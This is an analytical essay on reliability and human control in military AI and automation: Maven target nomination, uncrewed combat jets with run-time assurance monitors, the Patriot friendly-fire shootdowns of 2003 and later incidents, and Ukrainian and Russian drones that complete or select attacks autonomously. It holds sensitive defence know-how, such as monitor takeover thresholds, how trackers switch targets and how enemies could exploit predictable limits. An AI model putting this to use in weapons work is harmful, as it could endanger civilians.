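People have killed many civilians by mistake without using AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In August 2021 an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. A fair comparison for Maven is a tired human staff working from paper files, and the software could easily do better in some respects.

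The law of war obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions and to assess information from all available sources. Software might be able to review everything about 1,000 sites in a day, which no staff could do. The ICRC, which urges caution about AI in decisions to use force, accepts that a well-designed system could help commanders meet this duty. At Minab, for example, a program that compared the latest image of each target with the one on file might have detected the new walls and entrance, and another could have searched public sources for schools.

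Engineers should set this kind of program to raise an alarm on slight evidence, much as an air force would for a crack in a rotor part. If it wrongly flagged 100 of 1,000 legitimate targets, reviewers would need about 17 extra hours at ten minutes each and some strikes would be delayed, but if it missed a school, children would die. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the program would have to recognise 299 known civilian sites in a row, with old and misleading records attached. Reviewers would also need to remember that a building without a warning may still contain civilians, since the students studied by Skitka and colleagues wrongly took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

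Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody checks, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up the same error. In principle, a force could use the hours that Maven saves to check each target for longer. The ICRC notes that American guidance already recognises "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. According to Feldstein, though, the military mainly deploys these systems to generate as many targets as possible.

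### Why advice may need a weapon's standard

A person reviews Maven's recommendations before a missile is fired, but this review prevents harm only to the extent that the person stops wrong nominations. In the invented example, 20 of 1,000 nominations came from outdated records, and reviewers who trusted the records stopped none of them. An autonomous weapon that chose the wrong target 2% of the time without human review would do the same harm.

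A targeting system can be more dangerous than a weapon in one respect, because a mistake in a shared database can send aircraft, ships and artillery to the wrong places across a whole country, while a ship's gun can misidentify only what comes within range while it is switched on. But the targeting system is easier to control in another respect, because the people who approve each target can stop the campaign after the first bad strike if they learn of it quickly. That requires prompt damage assessment by people who look for civilian dead as well as wrecked launchers.

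The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons, so commanders need a separate standard for software that only recommends targets. They could reasonably start by requiring the same evidence as for a weapon that picks its own targets, and relax that requirement only as far as tests of the human reviewers justify. Testers could plant wrong targets, backed by convincing but outdated records, among the software's recommendations. If reviewers reject 95% of the planted targets, the software can be less accurate than an autonomous weapon without causing more wrongful strikes. If they reject only 10%, the software has to be nearly as reliable as an autonomous weapon, because review would catch few of its errors.

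The test would also show how long a proper review takes, and that time should limit how many targets a force strikes. A cell with four reviewers on duty around the clock, each taking half an hour per target, can check 192 targets a day. If Maven nominates 1,000 in a day, the other 808 should wait, except any that threaten an immediate attack.

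## Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. When one of these jets is a few hundred metres away, its next turn may begin in less than a second, so the pilot can't delay it for a check the way an officer can set aside a building on a target list until somebody has checked it. The jets' software therefore has to keep them away from the crewed fighters without waiting for anyone's approval, and the pilots have to be able to foresee most of what the jets will do.

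### The first two aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are jets without a cockpit that fly with crewed fighters and take orders from people. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, which followed in October, according to Air Data News. (The Y marks a prototype, so the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.)

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot needs both figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If the centre of gravity is further back than the software assumes, the same command lifts the nose more sharply. The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General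 Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. Engineers changed the software, the Air Force reviewed the change, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May.

Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, as saying that the response supported the programme's choice to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". That choice is sensible when an uncrewed aircraft crashes in a desert, but it looks worse when a crewed jet is nearby. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters by September.

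The Air Force ordered both designs into production on 17 June, less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A's return. It wanted at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Buying two designs makes the fleet more reliable in one respect, because the aircraft come from different makers and a fault in one need not ground the other, so an exercise with the YFQ-44A went ahead in the week of the April crash.

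Both prototypes have now fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A first fired one in the summer (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*), and the Air Force announced the YFQ-42A's first shot on 30 November. The YFQ-42A fired at a digital target in secluded airspace (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*), so there was no real aircraft for the software to misidentify. At 95% confidence, one successful launch rules out only a failure rate of 95% or more. Engineers know much more from ground tests and the missile's long record on other jets, but the shot was a demonstration and added little statistical evidence.

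### Flight software and mission software

Each aircraft runs two kinds of software. Flight software keeps it stable, stops it from stalling or bending its wings, and lands it. Mission software decides where to go, how to manoeuvre against an opponent and how to use the aircraft's sensors and weapons. The Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this "software sold separately".

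Six companies may compete to supply the mission software, and three of them (Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace) hold options for production. The U.S. Air Force announced in February 2026 that their programs connect to the aircraft through an open architecture, a set of common rules that lets it integrate technology from any vendor. In a simplified example, the mission program might request a climb to 9,000 metres on an easterly heading. The flight software would then calculate the engine power and the position of each control surface, and block a climb too steep for the aircraft to sustain.

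Separating the flight software from the tactical software matters for reliability because tactics have to change whenever an enemy finds a weakness in them, and testers can't repeat a full set of safety trials nearly that fast. The separation lets programmers rewrite how the aircraft fights without invalidating the evidence that it flies safely.

They can do so only if the earlier trials covered every command that the new mission program may send. One program might command gentle turns, and the next might command ten violent reversals in a minute. The flight software would have to carry out those reversals even though nobody had tested it that way. Testers should therefore run the flight software against the hardest sequence of commands that the rules permit, regardless of what the current mission program sends. The April crash is also a reason not to assume that the flight software is already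 reliable.

The separation may also reduce the benefit of buying two aircraft designs. If the Air Force installs one company's mission program in both, a flaw in the program's tactics will appear in all 500 jets. Keeping a second supplier's program tested and ready to load would be a cheap precaution.

### How run-time assurance works

Some mission software learns its manoeuvres from simulated fights, and engineers can't read through a large neural network to confirm that it will never steer into a friendly aircraft. Run-time assurance gets round this by putting a simple, verified monitor between the learned controller and the aircraft. Several times a second, the system goes through four steps:

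1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a hard left turn.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the aircraft by the time of the next check.
3. From the predicted position, the monitor calculates whether a backup controller could still keep the aircraft within every limit, such as a minimum height, a minimum distance from other aircraft or the edge of the permitted airspace.
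4. If the backup could do so, the action goes ahead. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once, flies the aircraft to safety and then returns control.

The third step is the most important because a monitor that acted only when the aircraft reached a limit would act too late. A jet diving steeply at 600 metres, for example, may already be unable to stay above a minimum height of 300 metres.

In a simple case, an uncrewed jet approaches a crewed fighter from behind, and the two must stay at least 300 metres apart. The backup's only move is to slow down. The monitor has to intervene when the distance between them falls to

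d = m + e + vt + v² / 2a,

where m is the minimum separation, e the largest error in the measured distance, v the closing speed, t the delay before the backup takes effect (including the wait for the next check) and a the rate at which the backup can slow the jet. The last term is the distance the jet needs to stop closing. If the error is at most 50 metres, the delay half a second and the slowing rate 5 metres per second squared, the results are these:

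| Closing speed | Distance needed to stop closing | Distance at which the backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 250 m | 625 m |
| 100 m/s | 1,000 m | 1,400 m |
| 200 m/s | 4,000 m | 4,450 m |

When the jet is closing at 100 metres per second, the learned controller is unrestricted at a measured distance of 1,500 metres, but the backup takes over at 1,400. The jet covers another 50 metres before it starts to slow and 1,000 metres while slowing. It therefore stops closing at a measured distance of 350 metres, which means a true distance of at least 300.

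Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with a person flying instead of a learned controller. The automatic ground-collision system compares the jet's path with a map of the terrain and pulls up at the last moment. It has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had blacked out in a hard turn. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that Air Force testers tested improved rules in April 2026 to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by users.

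### What the monitor can guarantee

If the assumptions in the example hold, the jet will stay 300 metres away whatever the learned controller proposes. Engineers can prove this mathematically, without hundreds of trials of every new version of the mission software. A good monitor therefore justifies a lower standard of reliability for the software it supervises, at least with respect to collisions.

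The assumptions still need testing, and some are fragile. The example assumed that the crewed fighter holds its speed. If its pilot decelerates at 2 metres per second squared at the wrong moment, the backup has to take over at roughly 2,100 metres instead of 1,400. If the pilot brakes as hard as the uncrewed jet can, slowing down will not be enough at any distance, and the backup will also have to turn away.

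The monitor can also fail if its data about the aircraft is wrong. If the jet were 25% heavier than its software had calculated, the same braking force would decelerate it at only 4 metres per second squared, and it would come within 100 metres of the fighter. A weight error contributed to the crash of the YFQ-42A in April. A backup that takes its figures from the same source as the main controller will share any errors in them, so the two should use independent sources.

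Cautious assumptions also increase the distance at which the backup takes over, so it will more often interrupt manoeuvres that would have ended safely. An aircraft that breaks off at four kilometres is of little use in a close fight, and an enemy who knew about the rule could fly straight at the jet to make it turn away. The Air Force could apply the limit only to friendly aircraft, but the monitor would then depend on correctly identifying the other aircraft, which is much harder to verify than a distance.

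A monitor can enforce a limit only on something it can measure and predict, so its guarantee doesn't cover target identification. Keeping the jet 300 metres from an airliner doesn't stop the jet from firing at it. A monitor can usefully block every weapon outside a marked area, or until a person has given permission, but it can't verify that the person or the mission software chose the right target. It also doesn't ensure good tactics, since an uncrewed jet could obey every limit and still leave its partner alone with two enemy fighters.

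A force should therefore set separate requirements for these failures. For collisions, it needs a proof, with tests of each assumption behind it. For tactics, it can accept software that loses some fights if commanders know roughly how many. The monitor does not justify a lower standard for the choice of target, so the software should meet the same standard there as any other system that recommends or selects targets. If the software itself selected targets and fired, it would also come under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

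### From the X-62A dogfights to the present

The best-known flights by learned controllers took place in the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force rebuilt so that experimental software could fly it. In 2023, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used the aircraft in the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI-controlled jet (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing*, 2025).

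According to figures DARPA released in April 2024, the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and programmers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. The jet began with defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 and progressed to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the two aircraft were about 1.1 seconds apart. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA reported no breach of the training rules that keep aircraft apart, and it didn't announce who won.

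This was impressive at the time, and the clean safety record is the more useful part. But 21 flights without a breach rule out only a breach rate of about 13% or more per flight. Strictly, even that bound assumes the software stayed the same, whereas nearly 5,000 lines changed per flight on average and no version flew for long. The flights also had safety pilots, who made it reasonable to fly unproven software close to another jet, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to switch the software off.

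In May 2024, the X-62A pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour with Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, on board (Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight was more a show of confidence than a new test. A bigger step came in April 2026, when AI agents had to work from a real sensor, a pod that detects the heat of other aircraft. They carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). If no attempts failed, 27 successes rule out a failure rate of about 11% or more. But intercepts on the same flight share weather and other conditions, and counting each flight as one trial rules out only failure rates of about 31% or more.

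The work has since spread beyond one unusual aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet. Engineers had added a kit without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the project, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in the confusion of war. He was referring mainly to fights beyond visual range, in which several aircraft have to coordinate and their sensors may give conflicting readings.

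### What a pilot needs to foresee

*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot gave an Anduril aircraft "high-level directives". A pilot flying a fighter has no time to steer a second jet, so such orders are unavoidable, but they leave more decisions to the machine. The pilot knows which way the jet will point after an order to turn east, but a jet ordered to search the airspace to the north could be almost anywhere in it, at any height and facing any way.

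The pilot can't foresee every turn the uncrewed jet will make and doesn't need to, as long as they know which airspace it will stay out of, what it will do with an order it can't carry out, and whether it might fire without being told to. To keep the jet out of the pilot's airspace, the two aircraft can fly in separate altitude blocks, with a monitor to enforce the boundary. The uncrewed jet can then manoeuvre unpredictably below 7,000 metres while the crewed fighter flies above 8,000. Separate blocks become impractical when both aircraft have to chase the same opponent, which is when the pilot most needs experience of how the jet behaves.

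Testers can measure this kind of predictability by freezing a simulated fight at random moments and asking the pilot to mark where the uncrewed jet will be in five seconds and say whether it is about to fire. If the pilot predicts its position correctly 95% of the time but its firing only 70% of the time, the aircraft may be safe to fly beside but unfit to carry missiles. A pilot's score with one version of the mission software doesn't carry over to the next, so the "easily updatable software" that the Air Force wants could leave pilots with habits that fit the previous version. Each update should come with a list of changes in behaviour and enough practice for pilots to regain their earlier scores, even if that slows the updates.

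An uncrewed jet can be predictable to its crewed partner without being predictable to the enemy, because the partner knows its orders, the height blocks and the agreed signals. An enemy can learn to aim left at a pilot who always breaks left when a missile approaches. The jet could instead choose left or right at random, so that an enemy guessed correctly only half the time, and stay within its height block, so that either turn was safe for the partner.

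The objection is stronger against the fixed limits. An enemy who watches enough flights, or recovers one of 500 aircraft, could learn at what distance the backup takes over and which way the aircraft turns. The Air Force can vary the direction of the escape when both directions are safe, and it can change some distances between missions. It shouldn't make the minimum separation uncertain to confuse the enemy, since the pilot alongside relies on it. Where protecting the pilot conflicts with confusing the enemy, a force may reasonably accept losing a few more uncrewed aircraft.

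### When the radio link fails

All of this becomes harder when the pilot can't reach the jet. Mountains or the aircraft's own body may block the signal for a moment, and an enemy will try to jam it for much longer. Engineers have to decide in advance what the jet will do, and each choice has a drawback:

| Behaviour without a link | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the last manoeuvre | The partner can foresee it for a few seconds | At 250 m/s, the jet is 15 km away after a minute |
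| Rejoin the crewed fighter | The jet stays with its partner | It may follow the wrong aircraft or come too close |
| Fly home by an agreed route | Everyone on its own side knows where to expect it | The enemy can remove it from the fight by jamming |
| Continue the mission | Jamming achieves little | Nobody can call off an attack |

A sequence of these responses is probably better than any one alone. The jet could hold its course for a couple of seconds in case the link returns, then move to an agreed altitude block and circle there, and return to base after a few minutes. Choosing the exact times matters less than making sure that the pilot knows them by heart and the mission software can't change them. The sequence therefore belongs with the flight software and the monitor, not with the mission software, which suppliers will keep replacing.

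The rule for weapons should be stricter and bar the jet from starting any new attack until the link returns. Some aircraft will be lost as a result, and the whole fleet may become much less useful against an enemy who jams constantly. Commanders will be tempted to let the jets finish attacks that a person approved before the link failed, as some cheap attack drones already do. The temptation is weaker than it would be with a crewed fighter, because an uncrewed jet puts no pilot of its own at risk by holding its fire, and if it fires after the situation has changed, it may hit the partner it was supposed to protect.

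Before the YFQ-42A fired a missile, it flew with inert weapons to check that it carried out its operators' commands precisely, according to an Air Force release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). Testers should check just as carefully what the aircraft does when it stops receiving commands. They could cut the link at random moments, including halfway through a turn towards the crewed fighter and one second after an order to fire, and each time ask the fighter's pilot to predict what the uncrewed jet will do next.

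## Patriot air defence and the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

If an air-defence battery holds its fire when in doubt, a missile may hit the people it protects. For that reason, the US Army let its Patriot system fire with very little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aviators.

### How Patriot classifies and engages a target

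A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects, and a computer sorts them into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signal). The computer classifies each object by its flight path, its point of origin and whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer with a code. The operators see each object's classification as a symbol on a screen.

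In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly jets also fly. Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent more than 35 years working with Patriot, found its rules too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases reliably. The Army's first guidance was not to use automatic mode, but it used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because semi-automatic mode was too slow.

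Some invented numbers show how little time the crew has to decide. Suppose the radar detects a ballistic missile 90 km away, flying at 1,500 metres per second, and the battery has to hit it at least 15 km out. The missile covers those 75 km in 50 seconds. If the computer needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 15 to reach the target, the crew has 25 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, it has 2.5 seconds for each.

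### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

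The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

The battery's equipment for the encrypted IFF mode worked, but it had no codes loaded for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft also used. A power failure might have silenced both modes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer decided to fire.

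The computer's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. However, Bode and Watts (2021) point out in *Meaning-less Human Control* that a system with narrower rules may fail to recognise a real missile that flies a little slower than expected. An engineer could read the programmed rules, but that didn't make the system predictable to its crew, whose training had not focused on false alarms.

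If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had taught them to fire early and trust the system, which amounts to training them in automation bias. The American inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two inquiries are compatible because the rules the crew followed were not good enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

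### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted each target checked again before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire a missile until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused them to fire. A Patriot interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. Hawley believes that this one searched for a ballistic missile and found an F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit the jet as Lieutenant Nathan White was flying it back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, killing him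 instantly.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who it thought had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, and the board's criticism does seem to focus on too late a point in the sequence. The system did what automatic mode was designed to do with a ready launcher, but the director either didn't know the batteries were in that mode or forgot what it meant. This failure of predictability allowed a false track to lead to a death. An ordinary-sounding order had a lethal effect because of the standby rule, which commanders had added as a safeguard within about the previous ten days.

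### Rare errors among thousands of friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries in the field, friendly aircraft could have come into a battery's view millions of times. The board argued that even a very unlikely error becomes probable with that many opportunities.

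Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the Army called unacceptable. Measured per flight, the rate was about one in 20,000, or two losses in 41,000 flights. The rate per engagement matters to a crew deciding whether to believe a launch warning, and the rate per flight matters to an engineer deciding how good the software has to be.

A hypothetical campaign of 40,000 friendly flights shows how strict that second standard is. Suppose IFF fails to get a reply from 1% of friendly aircraft, and 1% of friendly flight paths resemble a missile's. If the two are independent, the system misclassifies one flight in 10,000, so the expected number of errors is four. If IFF fails 10% of the time, the expected number is 40.

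| Misclassification rate | Expected errors in 40,000 flights | Chance of at least one error | Error-free flights needed to show the rate is no higher, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 98% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 33% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 4% | About 3 million |

The crew may catch a misclassification before the battery fires. But no force will fly three million test sorties past a battery, so it has to reduce how often an error could kill someone, for example by switching off automatic fire when friendly aircraft are returning.

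An aircraft's failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is poor evidence that it is hostile. If 1% of the 40,000 friendly flights didn't answer, there would be 400 silent friendly flights, compared with nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

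### What changed after 2003

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to ask for permission to shoot at a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

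The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing the IFF problem, improving the links between air-defence systems and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command called for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these and the inquiry board's other recommendations in 2004.

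The US Army added oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that the courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of error kept appearing in trials of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

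The Army had been warned about the dangers of automated air defence. Hawley had written a paper on them in 1992, after reports of near misses in the 1991 war, and had urged caution about automatic mode. The Army instead reduced crews' training and experience. After the 2003 deaths, a senior specialist on the investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

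### How much influence operators have

Bode and Watts examined 28 air-defence systems and concluded that decades of automation have made human control over some decisions meaningless. They say real control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture, and the tactical director on 2 April apparently lost track of how the system would behave.

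"Meaningless" is too strong for the Tornado case, since waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto, while the British board put the time at about a minute. But a minute is of limited use to a crew that can't get any new evidence in that time.

Leaving the decision to a human instead of the computer does not prevent misidentification. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. Iranian officials said that the operator mistook it for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them.

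They hold that human control matters most at the moment of use. That is right for a slow aircraft that a crew can call on the radio. Against ballistic missiles, though, human control has to come mostly from the choices people make beforehand about modes, areas and classes of target, because 2.5 seconds is too short for even a well-trained crew to think.

### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

Automation contributed to one shootdown in December 2024, though a person decided to fire. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those Yemen's Houthi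 forces were firing that night.

The ship's IFF and Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had both failed repeatedly. Yet Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the people on watch believed both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on their displays as "unknown". The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although a voice on the radio had said "Stop shooting at us".

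The Navy found the IFF software problem across its fleet and spent more than $55 million correcting its ships' Aegis combat systems. Investigators still judged that the commanding officer's decision to fire was wrong given the information available. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only poor joint training, cohesion and backup from colleagues. The ship had spent just seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. The software problem and these human failings both seem necessary to explain the incident. As with the Tornado, the most dangerous part of the equipment failure was that nobody relying on the equipment knew about it.

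The other two cases involve aircraft firing on aircraft, and there is no public evidence that automation played a part in either. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single pilot responding to Iranian drones may have fired all three missiles. Three Iranian airmen later claimed on state television that their intrusion had caused the confusion, according to Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026).

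On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The phrase could mean a pilot's mistake, a software fault or both.

### When automatic fire is justified

Despite his criticism, Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who checked each shot could fail to stop missiles that the system would have hit. The Defense Science Board also accepted that heavy missile attacks require a largely automatic design, but objected that in Iraq in 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

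Suppose that checking each shot would prevent three of the four errors in the invented campaign but let one of the nine missiles through. With two people in each aircraft, the checks would save six lives. They would be worth it if the missile fell in empty desert, but not if it hit a barracks and killed 20. If 200 missiles were coming and every friendly aircraft was on the ground, automatic fire would be much safer.

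A force should therefore decide in advance when to allow automatic fire. It could limit automatic fire to tracks that behave like ballistic missiles and that a second, separate radar confirms. This would have made the false track of 2 April less likely to cause a launch. A person would have to approve firing at any type of target that a descending jet might resemble. Automatic fire would stay off in friendly aircraft's return corridors and would switch off when the warning of an attack ended.

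The crew also needs to know how the system behaves when part of it fails. If IFF or the link to headquarters goes down, the system should clearly warn the crew, stop treating a lack of response as a sign of an enemy, and require approval for every target except a confirmed ballistic missile. Holding all fire would be simpler, but it would let the enemy disarm the battery by jamming its link.

As with pilots who fly beside uncrewed jets, testers can interrupt an exercise and ask the crew what the system will do next, for instance if a launcher switches to ready status. A crew that gets the answer wrong shouldn't use automatic mode. Testers should repeat the test whenever commanders change the procedure, even if the change is meant to make the system safer.

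## Drones that finish an attack after losing contact with the operator

In Ukraine, enemy jamming often cuts the radio link to a small attack drone, leaving its pilot with no control in the last seconds before impact, whereas the crew of a Patriot system in automatic mode can still stop a launch if it acts in time. Engineers on both sides have therefore given drones software that can finish the attack without the pilot. The army loses only a cheap drone if the software misses an enemy lorry in an empty field, but a drone that follows the wrong vehicle may kill a passer-by, and the army may never find out.

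### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is automatic steering towards a target a person has already chosen. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that Ukrainian drones use it for the last several hundred metres.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how the Molniya, a Russian drone built from foam and plywood, can continue an attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator. The operator watches the drone's video and locks on to a target. The onboard computer then follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, without classifying it as a tank or a bus, and corrects the flight path to hit it.

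A simple tracker stores a small patch of the picture, finds the closest match in each new frame and steers towards it. It has to keep updating the patch because a lorry looks very different at 500 metres and at 20. These updates can make the tracker switch targets. If an ambulance passes in front of the lorry, the software may store part of the ambulance and follow that instead.

The operator's choice can also go out of date before impact. A drone that loses its link 600 metres from the target and flies at 30 metres per second takes another 20 seconds to arrive. A bus moving at 10 metres per second covers 200 metres in that time, so a road that was empty when the operator locked on may not be empty when the drone hits.

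The technology is now common. Trench Art reports that Ukraine's short-range drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and its mid-range drones did in 2026. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI functions, and CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025.

### Drones that search for a target

Some drones also search an area for a target that no person has marked. These fully meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, and there is much less evidence about them.

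Ukrainian military intelligence published details of one such drone, Russia's V2U, in June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and uses a neural network to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection, but an operator might have redirected the group, since V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still contained mobile-phone modems. Those recovered in October and November had no modem, which makes remote control much less likely.

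Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, says that in 2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their links to their operators near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. The government has not confirmed this and officially says it fields no such systems, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A former defence minister has since said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea.

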